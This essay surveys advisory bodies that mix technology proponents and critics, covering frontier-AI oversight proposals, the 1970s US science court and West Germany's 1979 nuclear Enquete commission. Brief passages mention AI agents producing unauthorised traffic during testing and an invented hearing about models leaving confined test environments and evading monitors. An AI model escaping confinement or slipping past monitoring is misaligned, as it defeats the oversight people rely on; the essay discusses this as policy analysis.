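# Advisory bodies on transformative technology that include both proponents and critics

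## What is proposed, and the dispute over advice without power

A mixed advisory body is a committee that deliberately includes both supporters and opponents of a technology and can only advise. People tend to propose one when a technology is new, powerful and bitterly disputed, and the officials who must decide about it cannot tell which experts to believe. Governments have set up roughly this kind of body for nuclear power, genetic engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The technology now under consideration is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

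Four features define such a body. Its members include both proponents, already known for favouring the development or wide use of the technology, and critics, already known for wanting to restrict, delay or stop it, or for doubting what its makers claim. Its remit covers a whole technology, not one product or licence application. It takes evidence from experts and also hears from the public. It can only advise, and a minister may lawfully ignore its recommendations.

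The word "already" matters because an outsider who distrusts the technology has little reason to trust a committee if none of its members is on record as sharing that distrust. Any committee will find something to disagree about once it meets, but the outsider cannot foresee those disagreements.

Members serve either as experts, who bring personal knowledge and speak for no organisation, or as stakeholders, who speak for an organisation or an affected group and may have to consult it before agreeing to anything. When the members cannot agree, the losing side may write a minority opinion, which the body prints with its report. US law requires federal advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints among their members.

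Consulting the public can involve little more than collecting comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2025) reproduces the form used to collect public comments on its draft. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked the three for a report on frontier models, and they posted the draft online and took comments until 8 April 2025. They promised to incorporate the comments in aggregate and publish none individually, so a Californian who responded could not trace a change in the report to anybody's comment. Public deliberation involves more than this, because ordinary citizens first learn about the subject and then discuss it in an organised way, and the organisers report the citizens' views.

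Three other institutions are easy to confuse with a mixed body. A regulator makes binding decisions; if it refuses a licence, for example, the applicant must comply or sue. A purely scientific panel assesses evidence without recommending anything. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) drew on such a panel, with representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, which gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. The United Nations now has its own scientific panel. A citizens' assembly, or the smaller citizen jury, consists of ordinary people, often drawn by lot, who have no public position to defend. A mixed body might well consult one, but its own members have taken sides.

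### Two kinds of critic

A requirement to include AI critics on a committee is ambiguous, because those critics disagree about the basic facts. Some think AI is dangerously powerful or soon will be. Others think its makers have oversold it and that the harm comes from people relying on it anyway. A committee can include one group and entirely omit the other.

In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) sorts opinions about AI by whether they hold that it is good or bad, that it works well or badly, and that it will advance and spread quickly or slowly. "AI Doom" is the view that AI is bad, works well and is moving fast. The main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton holds a milder version. "AI Denial" is the view that AI is bad, works poorly and will improve slowly. Examples are the linguist Emily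 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Few of these people would accept the label. Morris adds a milder position, "AI Normalcy", for the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades as electricity did. They also count as critics under the definition above, since they doubt the larger claims for AI.

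Experts are also split. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two outlooks, one seeing AI as an uncontrollable agent and the other as a controllable tool. Respondents who had never heard of standard terms from AI safety research were less worried and more likely to hold the "tool" view. The paper suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but the correlation isn't enough to show it, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

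The groups also compete for attention. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the "distraction argument" that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from harms that people, often in marginalised groups, already suffer. When the British government held its AI Safety Summit in 2023, civil society organisations wrote to the prime minister to object that the summit dwelt on remote existential risks and sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reports the letter.

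Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from autumn 2026, quotes Bender's complaint that the press believes industry insiders too readily, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and either ignores outside critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". Similarly, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute writes in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that even politicians who worry about AI's effects "are critics, not skeptics", because they accept that a revolution is coming. A committee made up of an enthusiast and someone with Yudkowsky's views would look balanced, but both members would already agree on that.

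Some committees leave out both the people who think AI is oversold and those who want it stopped. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state committees on AI, reports that one committee had 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups. One of those three belonged to a governmental organisation. The state committees consistently described AI as transformative, which the first group doubts, and unavoidable, which the second group rejects.

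The evidence on whether the technology works has gone heavily against critics who consider AI oversold. Morris cites new solutions to longstanding mathematical problems, serious software flaws that human security experts had missed, and the wide adoption of AI coding tools. These examples are hard to reconcile with Scherer's claim that systems built on language models are often counterproductive where accuracy matters. But much of these critics' case never depended on AI being weak. The concentration of power in a few companies is a problem whether or not the products work, and Scherer points out that loans for data centres fall due within a few years, so a crash could come even if AI proves transformative but more slowly than markets expect. That seems a sufficient reason to give these critics a seat, though not to give all their claims equal weight.

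Both kinds of critic may be able to serve on the same body. *Mind the Gap!* finds broad support in both research communities for the 2023 call for a moratorium on research, and overlapping technical aims, such as making opaque models easier to inspect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both Hinton and Narayanan as senior advisers.

### The case for such bodies, and the objections

The most common argument for including critics is that someone who expects a plan to fail will look for flaws its supporters don't want to find. For four centuries, the Catholic Church gave this role to the devil's advocate, an official who argued against each candidate for sainthood. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, note that canonisations rose sharply after the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983. This is limited evidence that the office prevented mistakes.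 The rise suggests that objectors slow approvals, but a pope who wanted more saints could also have caused it, and no one has an independent count of how many saints were undeserving.

Supporters also expect the public to trust a result more when people who share its doubts helped produce it. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of how to design oversight bodies, lists open meetings and published data as ways to allow scrutiny, correct errors and build trust. It presents this as a design principle and does not measure the effect. The remaining reason is democratic, because a committee that only advises leaves the decision with people whom voters can remove.

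There are plenty of objections.

- Questions about a technology may not divide into facts, which experts can settle, and values, which they cannot.
- Equal seats can create false balance, in which two positions get equal room although the evidence for them is unequal.
- A seat without influence can be a form of co-optation, a way to win critics over or keep them quiet.
- Members may restate their positions until the committee deadlocks or some of them walk out.
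- Companies have the staff and the motive to fill the table.
- The technology may move on before the report appears.
- The disagreement may rest on outlooks that no amount of talking will shift.
- The government may thank the members warmly and do what it had planned.

The last objection concerns power, and two recent proposals for overseeing frontier AI give different answers to it.

### A body that can only publish

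Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that a person has control only if they can notice serious trouble, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo the result, and if they would lose something by failing to act. By this definition, an adviser who can only warn, audit or recommend does not have control. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every AI laboratory to answer three questions in public: who inside can say no, who outside checks, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer counts only if it contains a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has done either.

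The authors propose a small independent body to judge the answers, whose only power is to publish. Their term sheet gives it five to seven seats, including one each for AI safety research, public health or another field with long practice in accountability, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI. No laboratory or fund being judged gets a seat. The members choose their own chair and serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members can remove a member. Laboratories and asset owners pay into a common pool, and no contributor may provide more than 20 percent of it.

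The body would publish each answer as it arrived, along with a verdict on whether it meets the four requirements and the reasons for that verdict. It would print the organisation's reply unchanged beside the verdict. It would keep a public register of who had answered and who had not, but would award no ratings or certificates. If no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years, it would dissolve and announce the fact. This sunset clause is sensible, because an ignored committee that keeps meeting gives the impression that somebody is watching the laboratories and funds.

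This is not a mixed advisory body, because it excludes the proponents with the most at stake, reserves no place for people who think AI is oversold, and examines only who holds control. But like a mixed body, it relies on publishing an opinion that others may disregard, so its precedents are worth examining.

One precedent is Lagrådet, Sweden's council on legislation, created in 1909. Its senior judges state publicly whether a proposed law is legally sound before parliament votes on it. They cannot stop the bill, but a government that proceeds despite their objections does so publicly. The other is Britain's Trial of the Pyx, on record since 1282, in which a jury of goldsmiths tests the Royal Mint's coins. Both are encouraging, but they have advantages that the new body would lack. Lagrådet advises a parliament that is about to vote, and the goldsmiths weigh metal that either meets a standard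 or doesn't. The new body would depend on laboratories choosing to answer and on investors and customers caring about the answers. The authors concede that if buyers, insurers and owners do not act on the answers, the first laboratory to give them pays for governance and gets nothing in return.

They see publication as only the first of three steps. The second includes the judging body and contracts that would place a supervisor inside each laboratory with authority to halt certain training runs, releases and uses of AI agents. The third step is law. Their model is bank supervision, where banks take a supervisor's quiet question seriously because everybody knows an order could follow. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

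### A board whose votes bind

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, and runs it as a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but asks what would make such a project safer. One proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model at a new threshold of computing power or to use a model internally for certain kinds of research. Reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test, might need a simple majority, while resuming training after a pause would need a supermajority.

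The cautionary example is the Interim Committee, which the US government set up within the Manhattan Project in 1945 to advise the president on nuclear energy, starting with the use of the bomb against Japan. A panel of four physicists (Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer) advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, officials created the panel partly to appease scientists who feared American first use of the bomb and an arms race with the Soviet Union, a motive close to co-optation. The lesson drawn is that experts need full membership and binding votes for their presence to be more than token.

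The example does not quite support the lesson. The four physicists reached a consensus in favour of using the bomb, so binding advice would have required the government to do what it did anyway. The scientists who objected, in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, were not on the panel. The panel lacked a dissenter, and giving its four members binding votes would not have added one.

The proposed board has the same gap. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose members for their understanding of catastrophic risks from loss of control or misuse, and warns against treating machine learning publications as a qualification. These criteria are reasonable for a board that judges whether a training run might end in disaster, but they would also tend to select people who already take the danger seriously and leave out those who think the whole project rests on inflated claims.

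Hastings-Woodhouse describes a middle arrangement between pure advice and a veto, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and then goes beyond it. The board oversees safety at the US nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it may reject them. The closest model for binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners make rules that reactor operators must obey.

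### What each side has to show

Those who defend advice without power have to show that ignoring it has consequences. The simplest way to ensure this is to require a reply, which leaves the decision with whoever already held it. Astrachan and colleagues conclude that influence need not depend on binding authority, and point to the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, whose recommendations agencies must answer. Defenders also have to show that the advice comes in time. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. A committee that reports twice a year is too slow for that sort of problem, though it might still help a legislature decide how to license the whole industry, since that work takes months anyway.

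The case for binding votes rests on more assumptions. A legislature has to grant the power, and the members have to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The experts also have to be right more often than the officials they overrule, and the four physicists give no particular reason to assume they would be. Finally, safety questions have to be separable from policy questions. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety, partly to avoid concentrating power in it, and leave strategy to the wider government, but admits that no clear line divides the two, because fear of falling behind a rival could change how much risk the members accept.

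Binding power would probably also affect who gets appointed. If a seat carries a vote that can halt a project worth billions, each side has a strong reason to keep the other off the board. A government gives up much less by appointing its opponents to a committee it can ignore, so a body that includes real critics may be easier to create if it has no binding power.

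## The science court proposed in the United States

The science court was an American plan from the 1960s and 1970s. Although the court would only have given advice, and the plan had a president's support and the endorsement of leading scientific societies, no full court ever met.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in the journal *Science* in 1967. He was concerned with "mixed decisions", in which officials have to combine unsettled science with moral and political choices. As Jurs explains in *Science Court* (2010), Kantrowitz distrusted the advisory committees that governments usually turned to, because their members often had preconceived ideas and little accountability to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the rest, keep those arguing a question from also judging it, and publish the results. Unlike in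 a mixed advisory body, proponents and critics would only argue the case, and scientists with no stake in it would decide who was right.

The article attracted little debate. In 1973 Allan Mazur, who had compared the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridation, independently came up with nearly the same idea. By 1976, Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court*, advertisements in the *New York Times* would list hundreds of scientists against nuclear power one day and hundreds in favour another day. By then Kantrowitz had added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges to his plan. He persuaded the Ford administration to set up a task force, which he chaired and which included Mazur. In August 1976 the task force recommended an experiment with several test cases. Journalists had already named the idea the "science court". Kantrowitz disliked the name, and Mazur thinks it caused trouble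 from the start because it reminded people of Galileo's judges.

### The procedure

1. The organisers choose an issue that the government must decide and on which experts dispute the facts. The task force wanted the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, to pay for the first case.
2. They set aside the question of what to do, and turn the rest into questions of fact.
3. Interested groups submit proposals to argue one side, and the court chooses among them much as a government chooses contractors. The judges are established scientists from neighbouring fields, who can follow the argument but have taken no part in it. A neutral referee runs the hearing.
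4. The advocates on each side write down the factual statements on which their case depends. Their opponents accept or challenge each one.
5. The two sides argue about the challenged statements in public and cross-examine each other.
6. The court publishes the statements that nobody challenged, its findings on the others, and a list of points on which the evidence allows no finding.

The judges would recommend no policy, because scientific training gives them no authority to choose one. Mazur used radiation as an example in his 1973 paper. Scientists may be well placed to say how many cancers a given dose would cause, but they have "no special wisdom or moral prerogative" to decide how many cancers a society should accept in exchange for electricity. Kantrowitz also wanted to stop scientists from presenting political preferences as technical findings, and a panel that makes no recommendation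 has less opportunity to do so.

### An illustration

In this invented example, Congress is considering whether companies should need a licence to release a frontier AI model. The court considers only what the models do, not whether to require a licence. A safety group argues for the critics and a trade association for the developers. The judges work in aviation safety, computer security and statistics.

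The critics first state that AI agents are escaping human control. The developers object that no test could show whether this is true, so the critics replace it with three narrower statements.

- In published tests, at least two leading models left the computer environment to which the testers had confined them. The developers accept this, and it goes on the list of unchallenged statements.
- The same models would do this in ordinary commercial use. The developers challenge it. Under cross-examination, the critics' expert admits that the testers had switched off safeguards that customers get, and the developers' expert admits that nobody has counted incidents among customers. The judges make no finding.
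- The developers' monitoring would miss most such attempts. The developers challenge this too, and produce a trial in which the monitor caught nine attempts out of ten. The critics point out that its designers had anticipated every one of those attempts. The judges reject the statement as worded, and add that nobody knows the rate for unfamiliar attempts.

Congress now knows that the experts really disagree about what happens outside tests, but it still does not know whether to require a licence. Senators can cite the report to support requiring licences until someone rules the danger out, or to oppose requiring them until someone demonstrates the danger.

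The example also exposes a problem specific to AI. Critics who think AI is oversold have no obvious place in a two-sided procedure, because neither team has much reason to ask whether the products do what their makers promise.

### Why no full court met

In September 1976 about 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had done the same, and the National Science Foundation was preparing to accept bids. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford. Carter had endorsed the general principle, but his administration let the experiment lapse. Kantrowitz concluded that politicians did not want an institution they might be unable to control. Mazur's explanation is that the new White House had other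 priorities but was not hostile to the idea.

The science court had its best chance of hearing a real case in Minnesota, where two power cooperatives were building a 427-mile high-voltage line across farmland. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset* (2020) recounts that a state council took over approval from the counties, held public hearings and rejected claims that the line would harm health. The courts upheld its decision. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on health and safety, and a mediator began negotiations, but the two sides never agreed on a procedure. According to a 1978 article in the magazine Rain, more than 6,500 people gathered to demand that the court also consider whether anyone needed the power, and that construction stop while it heard evidence. The plan then failed, and some opponents began dismantling the towers.

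Levie (2024) reports in *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* that the farmers regarded the court as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. Their demands seem reasonable, because a court restricted to health would have left out one of their main grievances, and without a halt to construction the cooperatives could have finished the line before the scientists finished their debate.

Kantrowitz pointed to two successes elsewhere. He said that the threat of a science court had been enough to bring doctors together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said that federal energy officials had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. Both were fairly narrow disputes among specialists. This fits the conclusion Banks (1980) drew from the Minnesota case in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*,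 that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions that divide scientists, but not once the controversy had reached the public. By that test, frontier AI as a whole is a poor candidate, but a technical question within it, such as how to measure whether a monitor works, might qualify.

Even a clear verdict might have had little effect. In the dispute over the sweetener aspartame, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appointed a board of three outside scientists, a body similar to the proposed science court. UPI (1987) reported that the board voted 3–0 against the sweetener in 1980, partly over fears about brain tumours. In July 1981 an FDA commissioner who had been in the job for less than three months overturned the decision.

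### What the small trials found

Mazur and Kantrowitz ran some partial trials. Mazur refereed one at Syracuse University on whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines are dangerous. The leading scientists on each side had testified at the same hearings during three years of controversy, but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Two scientists who believed the fields were hazardous gave Mazur a list of factual claims, which their opponents called vague and untestable. The two revised the list, and their opponents found the new version much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that it was possible to isolate the factual issues. Kantrowitz ran hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a residential area in New York State, and on the feasibility of the "Star Wars" missile defence.

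In these trials the experts disagreed about less than they had expected. Once they had reworded the extreme or imprecise claims, few disputes remained, and nobody could settle those because the data did not exist. Mazur therefore decided that the court could do without judges, since they would only report that the answer was unknown. A referee could instead help the two sides list the points they agreed on and the points they didn't. (Germany's parliamentary commission on nuclear power also worked towards agreement instead of a verdict.) Dropping the judges would also satisfy critics such as the environmentalist Barry Commoner, who saw the court as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science.

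In the trials, the side that was losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, but the winning side had to be prodded because a hearing could only endanger its position. If this holds for AI, whichever camp has more influence with the government will see little reason to take part. By 1993 Mazur recommended science courts only for universities, where they had at least educated their audiences.

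### The objections

The physicist Barry Casper argued that facts and values do not separate cleanly, because even choosing which factual questions matter requires political judgement. Mazur calls this kind of objection a red herring. He grants that values influence all science, but says that a court need only remove the blatant policy preferences that lead rival camps to report different facts. At Love Canal, for instance, one could ask whether the chemicals had made the neighbours ill without asking what to do about it. Mazur is right that such questions can be written, but Casper's point was about who chooses them. In Minnesota, the farmers wanted an answer to a question that the governor had left out.

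The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, whom Levie interviewed, adds that values also affect how much evidence scientists require. In public health, epidemiologists tend to accept many kinds of data and risk a false alarm to act early. Clinical epidemiologists prefer randomised experiments and worry more about unnecessary intervention. A model from Imperial College London that predicted 500,000 British deaths from Covid-19 could justify a lockdown by the standards of public health but not by clinical ones. Judges in a science court would have to choose a standard, and that choice would settle part of the policy. In the AI illustration, a panel that required less evidence might have made a finding where this one made none.

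Other critics disliked the trial format because advocates try to win. Jurs cites Abraham Sofaer, who thought adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, since its purpose is fairness. A fair hearing might also lend false authority to a weak finding. Mazur had argued in 1973 that polarisation might help, because two positions are easier to compare when pushed to their extremes. His own trials do little to support this. The progress at Syracuse came from written statements passed through a referee, and the hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth followed the etiquette of a college seminar. The trials are therefore better evidence for patient exchange than for adversarial argument. They did not test whether debate changes minds, but a later experiment examined this with people who were worried about AI and people who were not.

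Equal teams can also create false balance, since an audience sees one advocate on each side even when 99 percent of scientists agree. Levie fears that Pamuk's proposals could lend legitimacy to extreme views, given how many people misinformation campaigns have misled about climate change. Kantrowitz's version contained a partial safeguard, because the judges could declare a claim false. Mazur's version without judges lacks this safeguard, so a team that refuses to give up a false claim can keep it on the list of disputes, next to questions that are still unresolved. This apparently did not happen in his trials, but a company with billions at stake would have more reason to hold out than a professor at a seminar.

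Pamuk answers in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that open disagreement also shows people its limits, since they notice that the scientists are not calling vaccines ineffective. She also thinks that false beliefs may spread further if no respectable forum exposes them. In her essay *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, she asks dissenters to submit their findings to the same checks as mainstream science and to be open about their value judgements. She criticises the Stanford professor John Ioannidis for using a Covid study that had not yet been peer reviewed to lobby against lockdowns. These are good standards, but whoever chooses the experts has to enforce them. The audience also learns the limits of disagreement only if the experts are typical of their field, and an organiser who has to fill both sides may seek out a dissenter who is not.

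### Pamuk's citizen jury

Pamuk would keep rival experts and cross-examination, but replace the scientist-judges with randomly chosen citizens and let them discuss policy. Citizens would start a case by petition. *Judging the Science*, a review of her book in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of choosing among climate policies with the same emissions target. The petitioners would receive some public funding to argue one side, and the court's staff would recruit experts for the other. The jury would question the experts, deliberate and recommend a policy.

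The recommendation would not bind anyone, because the jurors are unelected and most of the public takes no part in the process. In Democracy Paradox's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (2021), however, Pamuk suggests requiring policymakers to consider it, and to hold another court if they reject it.

This version deals well with the objection about facts and values, because jurors could weigh the need for a power line together with its risks, and a petition would let the farmers choose the question. It also removes the fear of a scientific authority that rules on the truth, since the jury decides only which policy to recommend for now, and a later court can reopen the matter. The winning side, if reluctant to take part, could no longer prevent a hearing by staying away, although its best scientists might still decline to appear.

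The format still rewards skilful advocacy, which may mislead laypeople more easily than scientists. Pamuk cites research showing that ordinary citizens cope well with complex decisions on juries and similar bodies, but concedes that her court would need a more scientifically literate public. False balance may also get worse. If petitioners propose something that nearly every expert supports, the staff must find experts to oppose it, and the court no longer has scientist judges who could say that those experts' claims are false.

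Governments could also go on ignoring the advice. President Macron promised to take all the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate to the legislature and broke the promise. Pamuk believes the convention had considerable influence anyway, but accepts that politicians need to be held to such commitments more firmly. Her rule about a second court would make a refusal slower and more embarrassing, but a government could refuse again. The delay may even suit the government. In Minnesota, for example, a second hearing would have given the cooperatives more time to build.

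## Germany's parliamentary commission on nuclear power

In 1979 the West German parliament, the Bundestag, appointed supporters and opponents of nuclear power to a single commission. The members had to write a joint report on energy policy, whereas the planned science court would have had rival experts argue before judges. They agreed unanimously on a description of four possible energy futures, two of them without nuclear power, but disagreed about which of the four was realistic or desirable.

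The most urgent question concerned the SNR 300, a reactor under construction at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a prototype fast breeder, a type of reactor that turns otherwise useless uranium into plutonium and can in principle produce more fuel than it consumes. Supporters hoped breeders would free the country from imported fuel, while opponents feared a severe accident and a trade in plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. In December 1978 the Bundestag allowed construction to continue, but said it expected a fundamental debate and another vote before the reactor began operating. It wanted a commission to prepare for that vote.

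The Bundestag chose an Enquete commission, in which members of parliament and outside experts study a large subject together and can only make recommendations. A quarter of the Bundestag can force the creation of one, but in this case both the government and the opposition wanted it. The Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1979), a committee report on the plan, describes their disagreement over its size and lifespan. The governing Social Democrats (SPD) and Free Democrats (FDP) asked for seven experts. The opposition Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) asked for six, so that politicians would outnumber experts, and wanted the commission to dissolve after its first report to keep it out of the election campaign. Neither opposition request succeeded, and on 29 March 1979 the Bundestag voted unanimously for a commission of seven politicians and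 eight experts, with a report due by 31 May 1980.

### The members

The parties nominated the experts. The foreword to the commission's report, *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (Bundestag, 1980), confirms that the experts' attitudes to nuclear power differed. Their jobs and the documents they signed show where most of them stood, although nobody labelled them as supporters or critics.

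Three were critics or close to them. Günter Altner came from the Institute for Applied Ecology in Freiburg, whose study *Die Energiewende* provided the energy savings figures for the most frugal of the four futures. Dieter von Ehrenstein, a nuclear physicist in Bremen, wrote a joint assessment with Altner. Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich, a philosopher of nature in Essen, had come up with the idea of testing energy systems for "social compatibility", meaning whether they fit a society's order and development.

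Four others leaned towards nuclear power. Wolf Häfele, then at a research institute near Vienna, had led West Germany's breeder programme. Klaus Knizia came from the electricity company VEW and sided with the three CDU/CSU politicians in a dispute over how much energy the country could save. Adolf Birkhofer, a specialist in reactor safety, and Helmut Schaefer, an expert on power stations and energy economics, both taught in Munich and wrote a joint assessment. The CDU/CSU politicians used Schaefer's estimate that a strong energy-saving programme would cost a trillion marks over 50 years.

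The eighth expert, Alois Pfeiffer of the trade union federation, is the hardest to classify as a proponent or critic. He was also the closest to a stakeholder member, since the federation's unions represented both coal miners and people who built reactors. Among the politicians, the three from the CDU/CSU wrote one assessment together, while the three from the SPD, the chancellor's party, each wrote their own, a sign that the party was divided.

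### The chairman's condition

The members unanimously elected Reinhard Ueberhorst of the SPD as chairman and Lutz Stavenhagen of the CDU/CSU as deputy. At the first meeting, on 9 May 1979, Ueberhorst told them that nobody had to give up a position to take part, but that both sides had to accept a condition.

- Supporters of nuclear power had to help design an energy supply that would allow the country to give it up.
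- Opponents had to define political criteria, which engineers could translate into technical requirements, under which they would accept nuclear power.

The condition makes it harder for either side to simply repeat its position. Someone who has helped to design a non-nuclear energy supply can still call it expensive or unpleasant, but can no longer say that nobody has thought of one. An opponent who has named acceptable terms must consider whether a reactor meets them. Each side also benefits from its rivals' expertise. Häfele, for example, knew better than most environmentalists where a plan to do without reactors was likely to fail.

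An opponent who believes that no technical improvement could make a plutonium economy acceptable cannot honestly state terms for accepting one. A body that strictly applied the condition that members state such terms would therefore lose its most determined critics, whose presence might do the most to reassure a distrustful public.

### How the members worked

Between May 1979 and June 1980 the commission held 22 full sessions, of which ten lasted two days and three were hearings. Its experts also formed seven working groups, and Ueberhorst chaired their 24 meetings. The groups brought opponents together. In the group on the breeder reactor, for example, Häfele and Birkhofer faced Altner, von Ehrenstein and Meyer-Abich at seven meetings. The group on energy futures met nine times. The group on alternative fuel cycles, whose only members were the opponents Häfele and von Ehrenstein, never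 met.

A staff of seven researchers wrote studies for the whole commission, a working group or a single member, and reconciled competing drafts. This support mattered most to the critics, since a philosopher in Essen had nobody else to run an energy model, while Knizia could call on an electricity company.

The commission took similar care with outside advice. To hear the critics' case on nuclear waste in full, it hired Helmut Hirsch, who had coordinated an international review of the planned waste centre at Gorleben. It then put the same three questions to Hirsch, to the industry's reprocessing company and to the federal research ministry. This technique takes little effort and is effective because readers can compare the answers directly.

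The public had a much smaller part. Members met behind closed doors so that they could speak openly and move closer to agreement. They released no working drafts, although individuals could publish papers under their own names. Part of one hearing was public, with the American energy analyst Amory Lovins among the speakers. The commission did not meet with the national association of citizens' environmental initiatives until March 1980, three months before finishing its work. The privacy probably helped members compromise, but it also meant that the movement outside the commission had no part in the compromise and little reason to feel bound by it.

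### The four paths

The commission described four "paths" to 2030 instead of adding another forecast to the many that already existed. Each path was a consistent set of assumptions about the economy, energy saving and supply. In 1978 West Germany had about 10 gigawatts of nuclear capacity.

| Path | Economic growth a year, before and after 2000 | Energy saving by 2030 | Nuclear capacity in 2000 | Nuclear capacity in 2030 |
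|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3%, then 1.4% | Trend (15%) | 77 GW | 165 GW |
| 2 | 2.0%, then 1.1% | Strong (28%) | 40 GW | 120 GW |
| 3 | 2.0%, then 1.1% | Very strong (40%) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0%, then 1.1% | Extreme (50%) | 0 | 0 |

The savings are measured against the energy that consumers would need with 1980 technology. Breeders would provide about half the nuclear capacity of paths 1 and 2 in 2030.

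To build the paths, the members sorted their assumptions into three groups. The first group was the same in all four paths and included a fall in population to 50 million, larger homes, and households getting three times as much use out of electrical appliances. Because every path included these comforts, the non-nuclear ones did not depend on people living less comfortably. For the second group, which included the supply of oil and uranium, the members agreed on a reference value and an upper limit. The third group covered political choices, such as how hard the government would push energy saving and whether heavy industry would keep growing. A computer model then calculated how much energy each path required and where it would come from.

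This changed the question from whether West Germany needed nuclear power to what else would have to happen if it had none. On path 3, heating small houses would have to take 80 percent less energy, and the output of basic materials such as steel would have to stop growing. A supporter of nuclear power could agree that the country would need no reactors after these changes, but still doubt that any government would bring them about.

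A footnote shows how far this could narrow a dispute. Most members put the country's maximum energy saving between "strong" and "very strong", while Knizia and the three CDU/CSU politicians put it between "trend" and "strong". The two groups still disagreed widely, but they were now arguing about insulation, prices and regulations, on which evidence would accumulate.

One weakness of the method is that a path can be consistent but unaffordable, and the commission did not compare the paths' costs. Its treatment of growth was also questionable. The members calculated how much growth the available energy would allow in path 2, then assumed the same rate for paths 3 and 4 without showing that economies under such different policies would grow equally fast. They were more careful with an even more radical version of path 4, based on Lovins's "soft" energy, which they described only in words because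 they judged that too little was known to put numbers on it.

### Unanimity, majorities and dissent

The members unanimously approved both the description of the paths and four criteria for judging any energy system: economic viability and compatibility with international peace, the environment and society. They added that the weight of each criterion was a political matter that no one could settle with a model.

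The criteria were useful headings, but they met only part of the chairman's condition. They include the lowest possible accident risk and respect for constitutional rights, among many other things, but set no limit by which a reactor could pass or fail. The supporters had helped to work out a non-nuclear energy supply in considerable detail, while what the critics offered in return was much vaguer, at least in the criteria that everyone signed.

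The policy recommendations passed by broad majorities, according to the foreword. They covered the general direction for the 1980s, energy saving and renewable sources, reactor safety, nuclear waste and the breeder. The majority mainly proposed that parliament wait until about 1990 to decide whether the country needed nuclear power in the long term. Until then, the government should promote saving and renewables as strongly as possible, allow new reactors as demand required, and continue to develop advanced ones. Both camps would get ten years to show what their solution could do. The minority replied that it was already clear the country could not manage without nuclear power.

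Four of the fifteen members signed the dissenting footnote on energy saving. Three, all CDU/CSU politicians, opposed the majority's request that the next Bundestag let the commission continue. None of the experts who favoured nuclear power joined them, not even Knizia. With an election due in October 1980, the politicians had a party line to defend, and the experts were freer to cooperate.

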